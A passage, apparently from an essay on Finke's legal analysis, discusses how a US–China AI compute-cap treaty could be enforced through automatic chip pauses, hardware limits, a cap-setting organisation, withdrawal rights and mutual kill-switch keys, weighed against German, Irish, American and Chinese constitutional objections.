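Officials' response time would then be a problem. If they took twelve hours, a facility that needed 28 hours to reach the cap would exceed it by about 43 per cent. The software could instead pause the chips at once and let them restart after twelve hours unless officials had confirmed the breach. A false alarm would then stop work for half a day instead of three months.

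The officials could not come from the accused state, or that state could block its own penalty. In a treaty between two countries, that leaves only the rival's officials. Allies would help, because German and Irish officials could judge an American or Chinese facility with less obvious bias.

This design would fit China's position on human control, though not its dislike of outside judges. Germany could transfer powers to such a body by law if the treaty added a tribunal. The objections in Washington and Dublin would remain, because they apply equally to human outsiders. The Irish judges were worried about human arbitrators under CETA, and Americans would still face a penalty that no American official had approved.

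### Building the limit into the chips

Countries could also avoid the obstacles by delegating no decisions. Each could require manufacturers to build chips that physically cannot exceed a limit. The legislature would settle everything when it ratified the treaty, as it does when it bans a type of weapon. Germany would not need to transfer powers, and Ireland would probably not need a referendum. Congress and China's Standing Committee could regulate chip makers by ordinary statute. Courts could still review those laws.

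The main problem is that a chip can count its own operations but cannot detect whether they belong to the same training run as a model trained last month. A cruder rule could forbid linking more than 16 chips together. Each group would then need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but the rule would also stop many ordinary AI services that depend on larger groups. It would not affect chips that companies already own.

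Finke points out that a fixed limit also loses its effect as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train a given model halved every year, a run at the cap after ten years would match one about 1,000 times larger today. Somebody would have to lower the cap, or raise it once AI became safer. Finke recommends leaving that to a new organization and letting states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Giving an organization power over the cap would reintroduce delegation, so the transfer clauses would apply again.

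The right to withdraw matters because a country outside the treaty might catch up. Finke thinks this is a likely case for the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties' rule that lets states leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. A parliament could repeal a hardware limit immediately, but chips already installed would keep the limit until their owners replaced them.

Finke also describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. This solves the problem of the fixed limit because a key holder can respond to new facts. But every refusal to supply a key would be a new decision by a foreign government. Germany's constitution allows transfers of power to international organizations but not to another state, and Irish and American judges would have the same objections as before. Each country would also give its rival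 the power to switch off its chips.
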